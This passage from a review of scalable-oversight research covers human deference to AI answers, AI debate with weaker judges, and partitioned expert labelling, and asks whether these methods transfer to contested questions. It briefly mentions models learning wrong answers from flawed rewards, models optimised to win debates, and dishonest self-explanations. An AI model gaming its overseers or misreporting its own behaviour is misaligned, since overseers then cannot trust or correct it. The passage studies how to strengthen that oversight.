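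After doing their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that they treated support for any part of the answer as support for its conclusion. Another ten people did the same research without seeing an AI answer, and also scored 73%. Two of the ten did better than all 106 people in the main study, and two did worse than nearly all of the 106. Seeing the same AI answers may have made the main group's judgments more alike, though a sample of ten is weak evidence for this.

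The models in these studies are old, and the forms of assistance were simple. But the bias could easily affect safety work. A reviewer deciding whether a model is aligned usually knows what the model would say about itself, and may also know that it is right about most things. The specialists who audited labels for DeepFact did better than they or the AI had done alone, but they were working in their own fields.

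### Debate

In a debate, a second model criticizes the first model's answer, which gives the judge reasons to doubt it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with AI judges. A proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic, which is another copy of the same model, then agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The paper compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only the proposer.

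The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a program could check. The researchers used macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly. The table also shows how often judges did their own checking when they reached a correct verdict.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
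|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped three of the five pairs and had no measurable effect on the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right ones as before. This improvement is valuable for training because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them.

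Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show how much each condition matters. The smaller gpt-oss judge checked far less often when it had a critic, which resembles the deference that Recchia and colleagues found in people.

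Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a developer labeling answers could ask for a single independent criticism and skip further rounds of argument. The researchers did not train any model on the resulting labels, and a model that learned to win debates might behave differently.

One recommendation is to check that the critic is better than the judge at the task before using debate. This is easy for a programming task, since the developer can run the program. On a contested question, the developer would need some other way to establish that the critic's objections were right. If the critic and judge have both learned to treat unusual eyes as a sign of suspiciousness, the critic is unlikely to object when the judge does so.

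### Experts who rule out answers in their own field

Some questions are hard because they cross several specialties. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can still be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgments.

Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that field. If the specialist says no, the evaluator records one excluded option. A correct AI answer will never match an excluded option, while a wrong one will match it with a probability of 1 in K − 1. If q is the share of questions on which the AI system avoids the excluded option, then:

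accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the excluded one on 90% of questions has an estimated accuracy of (3 × 0.9) − 2, or 70%.

Labels that each rule out one option contain less information than full answers, so the evaluator needs more of them. The number needed to match the precision of one full answer is 1 + (K − 2) / accuracy, where K is the number of options and accuracy is the share of questions the system gets right. That is about 4 labels with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

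Yin and colleagues tested the formula on standard benchmarks. On medical examination questions, 300 excluded options gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as using all the correct answers. On a broader knowledge test, the average was 77% compared with 78%, but estimates from different samples had a standard deviation of 12 points. Combining excluded options with some full answers made the estimates much steadier. The researchers also used excluded options to guide an automatic search for better ways of organizing AI agents, and the resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

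No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers knew the correct answers and picked wrong options at random to exclude, so every exclusion was right. Real specialists would sometimes rule out the true answer, and the formula magnifies such errors. If specialists wrongly exclude the right answer in 5% of the exclusions, a perfect AI system's estimated accuracy is (3 × 0.95) − 2, or 85%, with four options. With 16 options it is (15 × 0.95) − 14, or 25%.

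The method also relies on each field to judge itself. If specialists in depression used the old Depression Index to rule out depression, no specialist from another field would correct them. The method is better suited to questions where each specialty is reliable but no one person knows enough of the specialties involved, such as finding which part of a large computer system caused a fault.

### From known answers to contested questions

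Researchers tested nearly all of these methods on questions with known answers, because they could not otherwise tell whether a method worked. Developers most want to use them on questions without known answers, such as whether a research plan is sound or whether a model's explanation of its own behaviour is honest.

There is a good case for extending the results to questions without known answers. Weak-to-strong training and unsupervised elicitation use correct answers only to measure success, not to train the student. Scientists calibrate radiocarbon dating on tree rings of known age, then use it on objects of unknown age. Similarly, a method that works on mathematics, common misconceptions and the gender of bloggers might draw on a general ability that also applies to harder questions. The blog task shows that such a method can work even when people are poor judges. Many contested questions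 also contain smaller ones that people can settle. A judge who can't assess a whole experiment may still be able to confirm a critic's claim that the control group was older than the treatment group.

A method that works on the test questions may fail on contested ones, because the two kinds of question may differ in ways that affect whether it works. People have settled the test questions, so the correct view is likely to appear throughout a model's training data. On a question that people have not settled, a popular opinion or a political leaning may be more salient than the truth, and Canavan and colleagues found that elicitation methods tend to follow whatever is most salient. The supervisors' errors are also likely to be ones that a language model has read about many times and can easily copy. Elasky and colleagues describe extending debate to such tasks as a hypothesis that their experiments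 do not test.

For factual questions, the case against seems stronger at present, but researchers could test it. They could train a model only on text written before experts settled a dispute, apply one of these methods, and compare the result with what the experts later found. The Depression Index would be a good test case, because in text written before independent researchers tested it, the favourable manual would outweigh the criticism. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar test for AI research agents. Success on many such disputes would be much better evidence than another high score in mathematics, although disputes that experts eventually settle may be easier than those that remain unsettled.

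Questions of value need a different test, because no later discovery will show which answer was right. Researchers could ask people with different values which answers they would accept, and check whether a method's confidence falls when those people disagree. The elicitation methods that Canavan and colleagues tested would probably fail this test, since the methods' confidence was nearly as high for political values as for arithmetic.
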